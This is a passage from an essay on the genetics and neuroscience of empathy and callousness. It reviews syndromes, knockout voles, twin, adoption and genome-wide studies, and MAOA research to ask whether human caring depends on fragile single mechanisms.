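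Williams syndrome is limited evidence about the effects of altering a single term of a reward function. GTF2I regulates other genes throughout the body. According to *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, its dose accounts for about 10 to 20% of the altered gene activity in cells grown from people with the deletion or the duplication. The deletion removes few genes but changes signalling across the brain, along with intelligence, anxiety and spatial skill. A man with a mental age of six might misjudge a stranger's intentions even if his social drives were ordinary.

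The syndrome also may not strengthen sympathy. Byrnes suggested that people who respond too strongly to others' distress will avoid it. The children in the hurt-knee study approached instead, so either their response was tolerable or their wish for contact outweighed the urge to avoid distress. To distinguish a stronger wish for company from stronger concern, researchers need situations in which staying away is kinder. They could ask people with Williams syndrome to choose between visiting a friend who badly needs sleep and leaving a present at the door, and compare their choices with those of people who have other intellectual disabilities.

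## People and animals born without one ingredient of empathy or bonding

Williams syndrome changes too much at once to show whether caring depends on any single ingredient. Other people are born without a much more specific ability, such as feeling pain or moving their faces. If caring requires that ability, they should grow up callous. Geneticists have run a similar test in prairie voles by deleting a gene that many researchers considered essential for lasting bonds.

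### Growing up without pain

According to a popular theory, we empathise with someone in pain by simulating the pain in our own pain circuits. A person who has never felt pain would have nothing to base the simulation on. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are in roughly this position, because their nerves do not transmit pain signals. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* describes how affected children accumulate burns, broken bones and bitten tongues.

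*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) examined how people born unable to feel pain perceive pain in others. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the twelve patients winced or pulled away from pinpricks, hard pressure or a temperature of 50°C. They rated the pain of imaginary events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face.

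They did worse with video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could neither see the victim's face nor hear a cry. On average they gave lower pain ratings than the control subjects and found the clips less unpleasant, and their ratings varied more. Patients who scored high on a questionnaire about sharing others' emotions gave higher ratings, but scores on it did not predict the control subjects' ratings. The patients' average empathy score was normal.

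Danziger and two other colleagues then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 control subjects as they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers had associated with pain, responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*) that his team had expected "a huge difference". The team concluded that these regions may register how upsetting the sight is, without simulating the observer's own pain. If so, an inability to simulate pain probably doesn't explain why the insula responded little when Jean Decety's psychopathic prisoners imagined someone else being hurt.

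The patients seem to have made up for their missing experience of pain with more deliberate effort. *Walking a fine line* notes that those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective, including the vmPFC. The control subjects showed no such link. Danziger suggests that the patients relate another person's injury to their own emotional pain, such as grief. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with several genetic forms of the condition still feel emotional pain.

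These people therefore lack one kind of suffering but still experience others. In Byrnes's theory, the brain detects another person's distress with predictors that learned from one's own distress, and a child's fear or loneliness gives them plenty to learn from. Whatever makes other people's distress matter to the child may be entirely intact. The evidence that it does matter is limited, because it comes mostly from patients' descriptions of themselves and their reactions to videos, and nobody measured how much they helped others.

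### Faces that cannot move

People with Moebius syndrome cannot smile back at others because their faces are partly or completely paralysed. The nerve centres that control the face and the sideways movement of the eyes fail to develop properly before birth. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* reports that the syndrome occurs in between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000 births and that most patients have normal intelligence.

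Moebius syndrome tests the theory that people recognise an expression partly by covertly imitating it. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* cites several experiments that support the theory, in which people became worse at recognising emotions when researchers interfered with their facial muscles. If imitation is necessary, everyone with a completely paralysed face should have trouble recognising expressions.

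Not everyone with Moebius syndrome has trouble recognising facial expressions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* compared 11 people with the syndrome with 25 others in five difficult experiments. Four of the 11 did worse than the comparison group in several experiments, four did worse in only one, and three did not do worse in any. The comparison group also set a high standard, since its members were highly educated young adults. In 2010 the psychologists Kathleen Bogart, who has the syndrome herself, and David Matsumoto found that 37 adults with Moebius syndrome recognised expressions in photographs about as well as 37 adults without it.

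Poor eyesight or poor perception of faces could explain many of the failures. People with the syndrome often have visual problems, and *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* describes difficulties with faces that go beyond recognizing expressions. Defenders of the imitation theory can reply that the paralysis originates in the brainstem, so the cortex might still rehearse a smile even though the signal never reaches the muscles. This is hard to rule out, but it is unclear how the cortex would learn to rehearse a movement the person has never made. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* instead proposes that people with the syndrome process expressions through an alternative brain pathway.

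Recognising sadness is also different from caring about it. Children with Moebius syndrome show smaller changes in bodily arousal when they process emotions. In Byrnes's theory, low arousal weakens every social reward, so these children might be expected to care less. No study seems to have tested whether they do. Descriptions of the syndrome do not list callousness as a feature, but this is weak evidence that it is absent, because the doctors who write them focus mostly on nerves, eyes and limbs.

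### Autism and callousness

Autism is not the absence of one component, and autistic people differ greatly from one another. It is relevant here because researchers long grouped it with psychopathy as a failure of empathy. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* recounts that the psychiatrist Christopher Gillberg proposed "disorders of empathy" as a term for all forms of autism.

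*Feeling, caring, knowing* compared the two conditions in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one were autistic, and 21 had serious conduct problems and strong callous-unemotional traits. Another 23 had conduct problems without strong callous-unemotional traits, and 31 had neither.

One task tested whether the boys could follow other people's beliefs. In a story, a boy hides some chocolate in his bag, unaware that a girl is watching through the window. The participants had to work out where he thinks she will look for it. Every callous boy scored the full 14 points, while the autistic boys averaged 13.2. That gap is statistically significant but tiny, since nearly everyone found the task easy. In a harder task, the boys described cartoon triangles that seemed to trick each other. The comparison boys averaged 13.8, the callous boys 12.3 and the autistic boys 11.2. Only the difference between the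 autistic and comparison boys was significant, but the callous boys scored about halfway between those two groups. With so few boys, the study could easily have missed a moderate weakness in the callous group.

Concern for victims separates the groups more clearly. The callous boys showed less of it, while the autistic boys answered much like the comparison boys. Boys with conduct problems but few callous traits also resembled the comparison boys, so conduct problems alone don't explain the callous boys' answers. However, the callous boys also had the most severe conduct problems.

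The wording of the questions probably helped the autistic boys. In a typical item, they were told that they had forgotten a friend's birthday and made him sad, so they did not have to work out how he felt. In everyday life, an autistic boy may say nothing to a sad friend because he hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, and be sorry when someone tells him. A callous boy may say nothing even though he noticed at once. A 2006 study cited in *Feeling, caring, knowing* found that autistic children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble both inferring thoughts and responding to feelings, and described this as a "double hit".

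*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) notes that autism studies consistently find difficulties with cognitive empathy but disagree about emotional empathy, which they have found to be lower than usual, normal or higher. This may be partly because some studies measure concern for the other person, some measure the observer's own distress, and others add the two together.

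Another likely reason is alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emily Kinnaird and colleagues found it in about half of autistic people and about one in twenty others. A man with alexithymia may feel terrible when his sister cries but be unable to say whether he is sad, angry or ill. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone they knew received painful shocks. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the anterior insula, and autism itself made no difference. Researchers who don't measure alexithymia can therefore mistake its effects for those of autism.

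Critics have good reason to say that researchers were wrong to describe autistic people as lacking empathy, because this confuses trouble reading others with indifference to them. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* reports that there is no consensus that autistic people lack empathy, and describes the view that their affective empathy is intact. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, added in 2012 that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, though they aren't diagnosed with a disorder for it. He called this the "double empathy problem".

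### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Human conditions like these arise by accident, so researchers cannot choose what is missing, as they can in animals. Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) recounts how Sue Carter, Lowell Getz and colleagues noticed that they kept catching the same pairs of wild prairie voles together, while they usually caught the closely related montane voles alone.

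Much of the later research concerned oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. It acts mainly by binding to a protein called the oxytocin receptor. Vole species that form pairs have these receptors in different parts of the brain from species that do not. Giving prairie voles oxytocin made them bond sooner than usual, and drugs that block the receptor prevented bonding. Experiments that used viruses to change the amount of receptor in particular brain regions gave consistent results, and by 2020 the receptor seemed necessary for bonding.

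Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested this by gene editing in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023). They made three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the oxytocin receptor, and confirmed that a radioactive tracer that normally binds to the receptor no longer did. Each mutant lived for a week with an ordinary vole of the opposite sex. It then had three hours to move freely between its partner and a stranger, both tethered.

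Males and females of all three lines preferred to huddle with their partners, as ordinary voles do. Most groups also attacked the strangers more than their partners, although the males of one line showed no clear difference. Mutant parents of both sexes looked after their pups. Mouse mothers without the receptor cannot release milk, so all their pups die within a day, but some of the mutant vole mothers raised their pups to weaning.

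The mutants were abnormal in some ways. The mutant mothers' pups were underweight, probably because the mothers released too little milk. Froemke points out that only about half of the mutant mothers' litters survived, compared with nearly all other litters, and that more of the mutant mothers died.

Later experiments also found differences in bonding. A follow-up from the same group, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested the animals after shorter periods together. After six hours, ordinary voles preferred their partners but voles without the receptor did not. After five days, both groups did. Reviewers called the evidence solid but asked for larger samples. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, voles without the receptor were also slower to form same-sex friendships, which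 were less stable.

Froemke therefore denies that the 2023 experiment showed that bonding doesn't require the receptor. He argues that huddling with one animal rather than another is a very simplified measure of a complex relationship. This is a fair criticism of the broader claim, but the experiment does refute the specific prediction that voles without the receptor cannot form a partner preference. The later results suggest that the receptor makes bonds form faster and perhaps hold better, so a test after a week would miss much of its effect.

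The earlier drug experiments still need explaining. The drugs may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor, voles may have two routes to bonding that normally work side by side, or development may have built a substitute because the receptor was missing from the start. If two complete routes were already working, blocking one in an adult should have done little, but blocking the receptor prevented bonding. The virus experiments, which don't share the drugs' side effects, gave broadly similar results. Together, these results favour developmental compensation.

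It is still unknown what substitutes for the missing oxytocin receptor in these voles. An obvious candidate is the receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, because oxytocin can also act on it. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in either hormone and no visible change in the vasopressin receptor, though they checked that receptor in only a few animals. Voles that lack both receptors would provide a better test. Removing the oxytocin receptor only in adulthood would show whether voles can compensate because it is missing from early in life. Common variants of the human oxytocin receptor gene are much milder changes than these mutations, so we can't infer much about their effects from the voles.

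A vole could bond with its partner without caring about its welfare, since it might huddle only for warmth or familiarity. Prairie voles also groom companions that have been through something stressful, and *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* describes this consolation as dependent on oxytocin. Whether voles without the oxytocin receptor still console each other would be more relevant to human caring than whom they sleep beside.

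### More than one way to notice distress

| Case | Missing or reduced | What survived | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Physical pain | Knowledge of what hurts; reading pain in faces; average empathy scores | Full reactions to injuries without a face or cry |
| Moebius syndrome | Facial movement | Recognition of expressions in many people | Normal bodily arousal; concern for others is untested |
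| Autism | Ease of inferring thoughts | Reported concern for victims, when told how they feel | Some inferences about beliefs and intentions |
| Callous-unemotional traits | Unknown | Most inferences about beliefs | Ordinary concern for victims; ordinary fear |
| Voles without the oxytocin receptor | One receptor | Partner preference after several days; care of pups | Fast bonding; stable friendships; normal pup survival |

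The human cases are good evidence that people can learn in several ways that someone is suffering. A woman who has never felt pain can read a face, a man who cannot move his own face can look carefully at other people's, and an autistic boy can be told how someone feels. In Byrnes's formula, all of these routes lead to *p*, the reading of how the other person feels. None of them would help someone whose arousal or friend-or-enemy signal was always zero, because the formula multiplies *p* by those signals and the result would also be zero.

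The cases are also a biased sample. Doctors recognise pain insensitivity because toddlers bite their tongues and break bones without crying, and Moebius syndrome because a newborn's face does not move. A boy born unable to find other people's happiness rewarding might look healthy, since he would feed, learn to talk and cry when he fell over. At eight he might be diagnosed with conduct disorder with callous-unemotional traits, and people might blame his parents. There is no known test for the missing reward, so nobody would call his condition congenital.

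The human rows of the table could therefore look much the same whether or not caring has a single point of failure. If it does, people with that fault may already be in studies of psychopathy, without anyone knowing what they lack. As with B.W.'s malformation, researchers would also miss anyone born with the fault who still came to care, here by some other route.

The vole experiment avoids this bias because the geneticists chose the gene first and then observed the animals. But they removed a receptor that cells all over the brain use to receive a signal, and left in place the cells that would compute a social reward, if Byrnes is right that such cells exist.

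## Twin, adoption and genome-wide studies of caring and callousness

Most callous people have no known deletion or faulty receptor. Behavioural geneticists try to work out how much people's genes and environments each contribute to differences in callousness. Twin and adoption studies can estimate this without identifying any genes, while genome-wide studies look for the stretches of DNA involved. The results bear on whether upbringing explains callousness and whether a small inherited change is enough to cause it.

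### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Suppose researchers ask parents to rate the kindness of their twins. The ratings of identical twins correlate at 0.50 and those of fraternal twins at 0.27. Both kinds of twins grow up in the same home, but identical twins share practically all their DNA, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The usual model divides the differences between children into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genetic differences, C is the part due to anything that makes children in one family alike, and E is everything else, including errors in the ratings. Then:

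identical correlation = A + C = 0.50

fraternal correlation = ½A + C = 0.27

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, so A = 2 × (0.50 − 0.27) = 0.46. The heritability of kindness in this sample is therefore 46%. C is 0.04 and E is 0.50.

The calculation assumes that the experiences that affect kindness are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. This is questionable, since identical twins spend more time together and people often treat them alike. If that makes them more alike in kindness, the estimate is too high. It is also too high if genes affect kindness in combination instead of adding up, because only identical twins share every combination. If kind people tend to marry each other, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant DNA and the estimate is too low.

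The model also counts some effects of upbringing as genetic. For example, an inherited tendency might lead to callousness only in cold families. Identical twins in a cold family would both have the tendency or both lack it, while fraternal twins would often differ, so the model would attribute the whole effect to genes.

### Callous traits in seven-year-olds

The best-known heritability estimate for callousness comes from *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), by Essi Viding and colleagues. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins on callous-unemotional traits and antisocial behaviour at the end of their first school year. The researchers selected 612 children whose callousness scores were at least 1.3 standard deviations above average, and looked at their twins' scores.

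This method, called extremes analysis, measures how far the other twin falls back towards the average. If the selected children score 2 standard deviations above average, their identical twins might average 1.4 and their fraternal twins 0.8. Those are 70% and 40% of the original gap, so the same doubling rule gives 2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.60. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that the figure in Viding's study was 67%. Genetic differences therefore account for about two-thirds of the average gap between very callous children and the rest, though this figure doesn't apply to any one child's callousness.

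Viding and colleagues also divided the most antisocial children into those who were very callous and the rest. According to the Progress Educational Trust, antisocial behaviour was 81% heritable in the callous group and only 30% heritable in the other. Growing up in the same family had no measurable effect on antisocial behaviour in the callous group but a moderate effect in the other. This supports Byrnes's view that antisocial people are not all alike, though each group had fewer than 250 children.

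Later studies mostly agree that callous traits are substantially heritable. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs from the same twin project at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Differences in the children's starting level were 76.5% heritable, and differences in how it changed with age were 43.6% heritable. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites a review in which heritability estimates ranged from 42% to 68%.

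In most of these studies, an adult who knew both twins rated them. Seven-year-old twins are often in the same class, and a teacher who can barely tell identical twins apart may give them similar scores for that reason alone.

### Empathy, helpfulness and money games

Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled twin studies and found a heritability of 48.3% for affective empathy and 26.9% for cognitive empathy. When researchers measured cognitive empathy with tests, the shared family environment explained another 11.9% of the variation. These results roughly fit the idea that people differ innately in how much others' feelings affect them and learn at home how to read those feelings. But researchers more often use questionnaires for affective empathy and tests for cognitive empathy, so the difference in heritability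 may partly come from the methods.

In the largest early twin study of children's prosocial behaviour, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin in 2006 analysed parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs. Heritability rose from about 30% at age two to about 60% at seven, while the contribution of the shared family environment fell from nearly half to almost nothing. Teachers' ratings at seven gave broadly similar results. Heritability can rise without any change in the children's genes. Older children may have more freedom to follow their own inclinations, or parents may see clearer differences between them.

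Parents' ratings can also produce impossible results. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour correlated at 0.37 for identical twins and 0.08 for fraternal twins. The doubling rule gives a heritability of 0.58, but heritability cannot exceed the correlation for identical twins. A model that does not allow negative values put heritability at 0.45. The very low fraternal correlation could be due to chance, to combinations of genes, or to parents exaggerating the contrast between fraternal twins by calling one "the kind one" and the other "the difficult one". The same parents' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.75 and 0.42, which fits the model much better.

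Tests of what people do tend to give lower estimates of heritability. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition*, had 344 seven-year-old twins identify emotions from faces and voices. The identical twins were no more alike than the fraternal twins, which suggests a heritability of zero. But the study included only 59 identical pairs, so each correlation between identical twins has a margin of error of up to about ±0.25.

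Two teams have studied how adult twins play economic games. In 2007 Björn Wallace and colleagues reported that genetic differences explained just over 40% of the variation in which offers Swedish twins would reject in the ultimatum game. In 2008 David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish and American twins play the trust game and found heritabilities of only about 10 to 20%, both for investing in a partner and for paying the partner back. Paying a partner back is the closest of these choices to caring, since refusing an unfair offer may just reflect anger, as it seems to in patients with vmPFC damage.

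Noise explains part of the disagreement between ratings and behaviour. A mother's rating summarises thousands of occasions, while a game records a few choices on one afternoon, when a twin may be tired or confused by the rules. Random noise makes both identical and fraternal twins look less alike. If the true heritability is 60% but half the variation in game scores is noise, the game will give an estimate of 30%.

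Ratings and tests also measure different things, so noise is only part of the explanation. A boy may be patient with his sister every day and still keep all the money in a game with a stranger, and his mother will rate him on what he does at home. Her own biases also affect her ratings of both twins. Neither method is clearly better, and combining several observers with repeated observations would be more convincing than either alone.

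### Children raised by other people's parents

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because the parents who pass on the genes do not raise the child. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues published a study of 561 American children adopted at a median age of two days. The birth mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, and the adoptive mothers later rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviours at 27 months.

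Adopted children whose birth mothers had been more seriously antisocial were somewhat more callous. A difference of one standard deviation between mothers was associated with a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between their children. The mothers' history did not predict defiance or attention problems. These results are good evidence of an inherited contribution to callousness, although a birth mother also provides the environment in the womb. The researchers adjusted for complications during pregnancy and birth, but such adjustments can't remove every prenatal effect.

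Upbringing mattered too. When the children were 18 months old, the team filmed some of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute clean-up task and counted remarks such as "good job". Children whose mothers praised them more were less callous nine months later, even after the researchers allowed for how callous the children already were. The association between the birth mother's behaviour and the child's callousness was 0.24 among children whose adoptive mothers gave little praise and 0.01 among those whose adoptive mothers gave a lot.

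If this is right, a warm home can cancel an inherited risk of callousness, at least in toddlers, and some of the heritability in twin studies depends on how parents behave. But a few minutes of praise is a weak measure of warmth, few of the children had serious problems, and the adoptive families were unusually well off. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a second paper with a similar result. Birth mothers' fearlessness predicted callousness through the child's own early fearlessness, and positive parenting again weakened the link. Both papers used the same 561 children, so the second is not an independent replication.

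A much larger study of the criminal records of 18,070 Swedish adoptees, summarised in *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, did not find this kind of interaction. A higher-risk biological family was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a conviction, and a higher-risk adoptive family with 1.3 to 1.4 times the odds. The two risks did not strengthen or weaken each other. Crime is a poor proxy for callousness, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. However, interactions between genes and upbringing often fail to replicate, and the evidence for separate contributions from biological and adoptive families is stronger.

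### Searching the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for specific DNA differences associated with a trait. They read hundreds of thousands of places in each person's genome where people commonly differ, and infer millions more from known patterns. At each place, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given version. The researchers test whether people with more copies score higher or lower on the trait, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.

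With so many tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce tens of thousands of hits by chance alone. Geneticists therefore usually accept a result only if it would arise by chance fewer than five times in 100 million.

Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, applied this method to 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had filled in the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire scored out of 80. No variant passed the team's threshold, which was twice as strict as usual because they also analysed men and women separately. The strongest candidates each seemed to explain about 0.1% of the differences in people's scores. But chance usually inflates the top results among nearly ten million variants, and correcting for this reduced the figure to between 0.0006% and 0.016%.

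Even 0.016% is a very small effect. If both versions of such a variant are equally common, people with two copies of one version score about half a point higher on average than people with two copies of the other. Women and men in the same study differed by an average of 8.5 points.

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of all common variants even when they cannot identify any of the individual variants involved. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant's association with a trait also reflects the effects of its neighbours. If thousands of variants each have a small effect, those inherited with more neighbours should show stronger associations on average. The strength of this pattern indicates how much of the variation in a trait the common variants explain together. They explained an estimated 11% of the variation in Empathy Quotient scores.

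The questionnaire covers both understanding others and responding to them, and it relies on people's opinions of themselves. Warrier and colleagues found that the genetic influences on scores overlapped with those on extraversion (a genetic correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean complete overlap). Some of the variants may therefore affect how much people enjoy company, which Williams syndrome shows is different from caring about others.

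Research on antisocial behaviour has had slightly more success. *Uncovering the Genetic Architecture of Broad Antisocial Behavior* (Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues, 2021) combined 28 samples with 85,359 people and found one location in the genome convincingly linked to antisocial behaviour. It is in FOXP2, a gene best known for its role in speech and language. Common variants together explained about 8% of the differences in antisocial behaviour between people. The team also added up each person's risk variants into a polygenic score and tested it on people outside the original samples. In 4,201 young people from Philadelphia, the score explained 1% of the differences in symptoms of conduct disorder, which is far too little to predict which child will be antisocial.

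The study is less informative about callousness than its subject suggests, because it combined measures of aggression, delinquency and conduct problems, and the genetic influences on these overlapped heavily with those on depression (0.63) and smoking (0.54). Of the tissues compared, the hypothalamus ranked first for activity of the implicated genes, which hints at support for Byrnes's theory. But this result was not statistically significant, so it may well be due to chance.

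Larger samples find more variants. Tielbeek and colleagues cite a study of about 1.5 million people that found 579 associations with a general tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour, inferred from traits such as smoking, cannabis use and ADHD. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), by Ted Schwaba and colleagues, reported 1,260 variants associated with the five main personality traits in up to 1.14 million people. The most relevant trait is agreeableness, which Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) describes as compassion, respectfulness and trust. A polite and trusting person could therefore score high without being especially compassionate.

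Schwaba's team also compared siblings. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between siblings cannot reflect differences between families. The associations held up well in this comparison, which suggests that most of them are not by-products of upbringing. The team also found little sign that people choose partners with personalities similar to their own, so the twin method's assumption that they don't seems to hold for these traits.

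### The gap between the two kinds of estimate

Genome-wide studies find much less heritability than twin studies of similar traits.

| Trait | Twin and family studies | Common measured variants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported empathy | About 35% | 11% |
| Broad antisocial behaviour | About 50% | About 8% |
| Main personality traits | About 50% | 4.8 to 9.3% |

Rare variants probably account for part of the gap. Warrier and colleagues left out any variant with a frequency below 1%, and many families may have rare variants of their own. In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, Michel Nivard, a senior author of the personality study, also points to rare variants.

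Noisy measurement is another likely reason, because very large studies have to use short questionnaires or combine different ones. Schwaba and colleagues found that common variants explained 9.3 to 13.3% of the differences in personality when they considered only questionnaires of typical reliability.

The twin estimates may also be too high, for the reasons given earlier. Nobody knows how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The true heritability of empathy is probably between the twin and genome-wide estimates. Genome-wide studies don't measure some variants, so critics are wrong to take the lower estimate as proof that twin studies are worthless.

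### Why heritability is not sensitivity

A heritability of 67% for callousness means that genetic differences account for 67% of the variation in callousness within a particular population. It does not measure sensitivity, which is how much a person's caring would change if their genes changed, so it does not show that caring is fragile.

Suppose everyone on an island would run into a burning house to save a neighbour, but some would hesitate for two seconds and others for four. If genes explain all of that difference, the heritability of hesitation is 100%, even though no one on the island is callous. Now suppose that caring depends entirely on one gene and everyone on the island has a working copy. The heritability of caring could be zero because the gene causes no differences between the islanders, even though a single mutation in it would end a person's concern for others.

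Simple arithmetic shows how easily a population study can miss such a mutation. The share of the differences that a variant explains is approximately

2 × p × (1 − p) × b²

where p is the variant's frequency and b is the effect of one copy in standard deviations. Suppose a mutation lowers a person's concern by five standard deviations and has a frequency of one in a million, so that about one person in 500,000 carries it. It explains only 0.005% of the differences in the population. That is less than a third of what the strongest variants in Warrier's study may explain, though those shift a person's score by half a point.

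Heritability therefore helps with a different step in the argument for fragility, the claim that upbringing does not explain why some people fail to care. The twin and adoption studies support a weaker claim, that inherited differences contribute substantially to callousness within the ordinary range of homes. Hyde's results leave open the possibility that parents can reduce callousness considerably. The studies also do not show that the inherited differences affect innate rewards. They could just as well affect attention, fearfulness or the ability to learn from punishment.

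The many small effects are better evidence about sensitivity than the heritability figures. Suppose that 1,000 equally important variants, each with two equally common versions, together account for a heritability of 35%. Changing one copy of one variant would then shift a person's empathy by less than 0.03 standard deviations. It would take more than 100 such changes, all lowering empathy, to make an average person as unempathic as the lowest one in a thousand. People inherit thousands of these small differences and most still care about others, so the value generator is robust to this kind of variation.

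But common variants are mostly those that do little damage, because natural selection tends to keep very harmful ones rare. This can happen even if selection does not act against callousness itself, because a mutation that badly disrupts a social drive will often disrupt something else as well. A random change to the same genes could have a much larger effect, as the loss of about 26 genes does in Williams syndrome. Still, the small effects of common variants are hard to reconcile with claims that one such variant makes people violent or unfaithful.

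Thousands of genes could each affect caring by slightly changing how many of the same few thousand hypothalamic cells survive or how strongly those cells fire. So finding that many genes influence caring doesn't mean that it depends on many independent mechanisms in the brain.

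## Candidate genes for aggression and social bonding

Before genome-wide studies became affordable in the late 2000s, geneticists usually used the candidate-gene method, in which they chose one gene in advance and tested whether people with different versions of it behaved differently. For example, a researcher might know that drugs blocking a dopamine receptor calm some violent patients. She would then read the gene for that receptor in 150 violent offenders and 150 other men, and check whether one version was more common among the offenders.

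Testing a candidate gene was cheap, and researchers had a ready explanation for any link they found because they already knew what the gene's molecule did. *Systematic meta-analyses and field synopsis of genetic association studies of violence* (Vassos, Collier and Fazel, 2013) describes how theories of brain chemistry guided the choice of genes. Aggressive people tend to have low levels of a breakdown product of serotonin in their spinal fluid, so many teams tested genes that help to make, detect or remove serotonin. But researchers can tell a plausible story about a great many of our roughly 20,000 genes, so plausibility does little to narrow the choice.

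### A Dutch family with no working MAOA

The strongest evidence for any of these genes comes from a rare mutation. The MAOA gene encodes monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. *X-Linked Borderline Mental Retardation with Prominent Behavioral Disturbance* (Brunner, Nelen and colleagues, 1993) describes a large Dutch family in which 14 males had a mild or borderline intellectual disability. The sister of one of them had consulted geneticists to find out whether she was a carrier.

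The team obtained detailed histories of eight of the men, and all eight had aggressive outbursts, usually in anger and out of proportion to the provocation. One raped his sister and, years later, stabbed a warden with a pitchfork for telling him to get on with his work. Another tried to run over his boss, who had criticised his work. At least two were arsonists, and stressful events such as a death in the family seemed to prompt the fires.

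Later that year, the group reported the cause in *Abnormal Behavior Associated with a Point Mutation in the Structural Gene* (1993). A change of one DNA letter in MAOA makes cells stop building the enzyme partway through. All five affected men the team tested had the change, and 12 unaffected male relatives did not. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one, so the affected men had no working enzyme. Women who carried the mutation also had a working copy, and they behaved normally.

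Doctors have since found a handful of other families with what they now call Brunner syndrome, and most of the affected males have aggressive outbursts. *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome* (Gravagno, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old man with a new disabling mutation in MAOA who has an intellectual disability, autistic features and phobias, but has shown no overt aggression. Either lacking the enzyme does not always make men aggressive, or he still makes some of it, which would fit his normal biochemical test results.

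Brunner syndrome shows that a one-letter change in a gene can greatly alter how a man treats other people. It is less clear whether it removes his concern for them. The Dutch men's outbursts came in bouts of one to three days, when they slept very little and had night terrors. Brunner and colleagues describe the men as shy and withdrawn, and did not measure their empathy or remorse. Much of their violence looks like a failure of restraint, as it does in some of the people who turned to crime after a brain injury. But one man used to enter his sisters' bedrooms at night with a knife and force them to undress, which is hard to explain as a loss of temper.

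### The common variant and childhood maltreatment

Most MAOA research concerns a much milder difference. A 30-letter sequence just before the gene repeats a few times, and the number of repeats affects how much enzyme cells make. *Emotional stability is associated with the MAOA promoter uVNTR polymorphism in women* explains that versions with three and a half or four repeats are more active than most others. The low-activity versions are common and leave people with a working enzyme.

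In 2002 the psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues studied this variant in 442 men from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. About 37% had a low-activity version. On average, these men were no more antisocial than the others, but the link between childhood maltreatment and later antisocial behaviour was nearly three times as strong in them (0.68) as in the rest (0.24). Maltreated men with a low-activity version made up 12% of the group but accounted for 44% of the group's convictions for violence.

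In a news release from UW–Madison, her university at the time, Moffitt said that the combination predicted antisocial behaviour about as well as high cholesterol predicts heart disease. The most dramatic figure, that 85% of severely maltreated boys with a low-activity version became antisocial in some way, was based on only about 13 boys.

Other teams quickly tried to repeat the result, and two meta-analyses supported it. Julia Kim-Cohen led the earlier one, *MAOA, maltreatment, and gene-environment interaction predicting children's mental health* (2006), which also reported new data on 975 seven-year-old boys. Caspi and Moffitt were among her co-authors, so it was not an independent check. Byrd and Manuck's *MAOA, Childhood Maltreatment, and Antisocial Behavior* (2014) pooled 27 studies and again found that maltreatment predicted antisocial behaviour more strongly in males with a low-activity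 version of the gene. In females, any effect was weaker and in the opposite direction.

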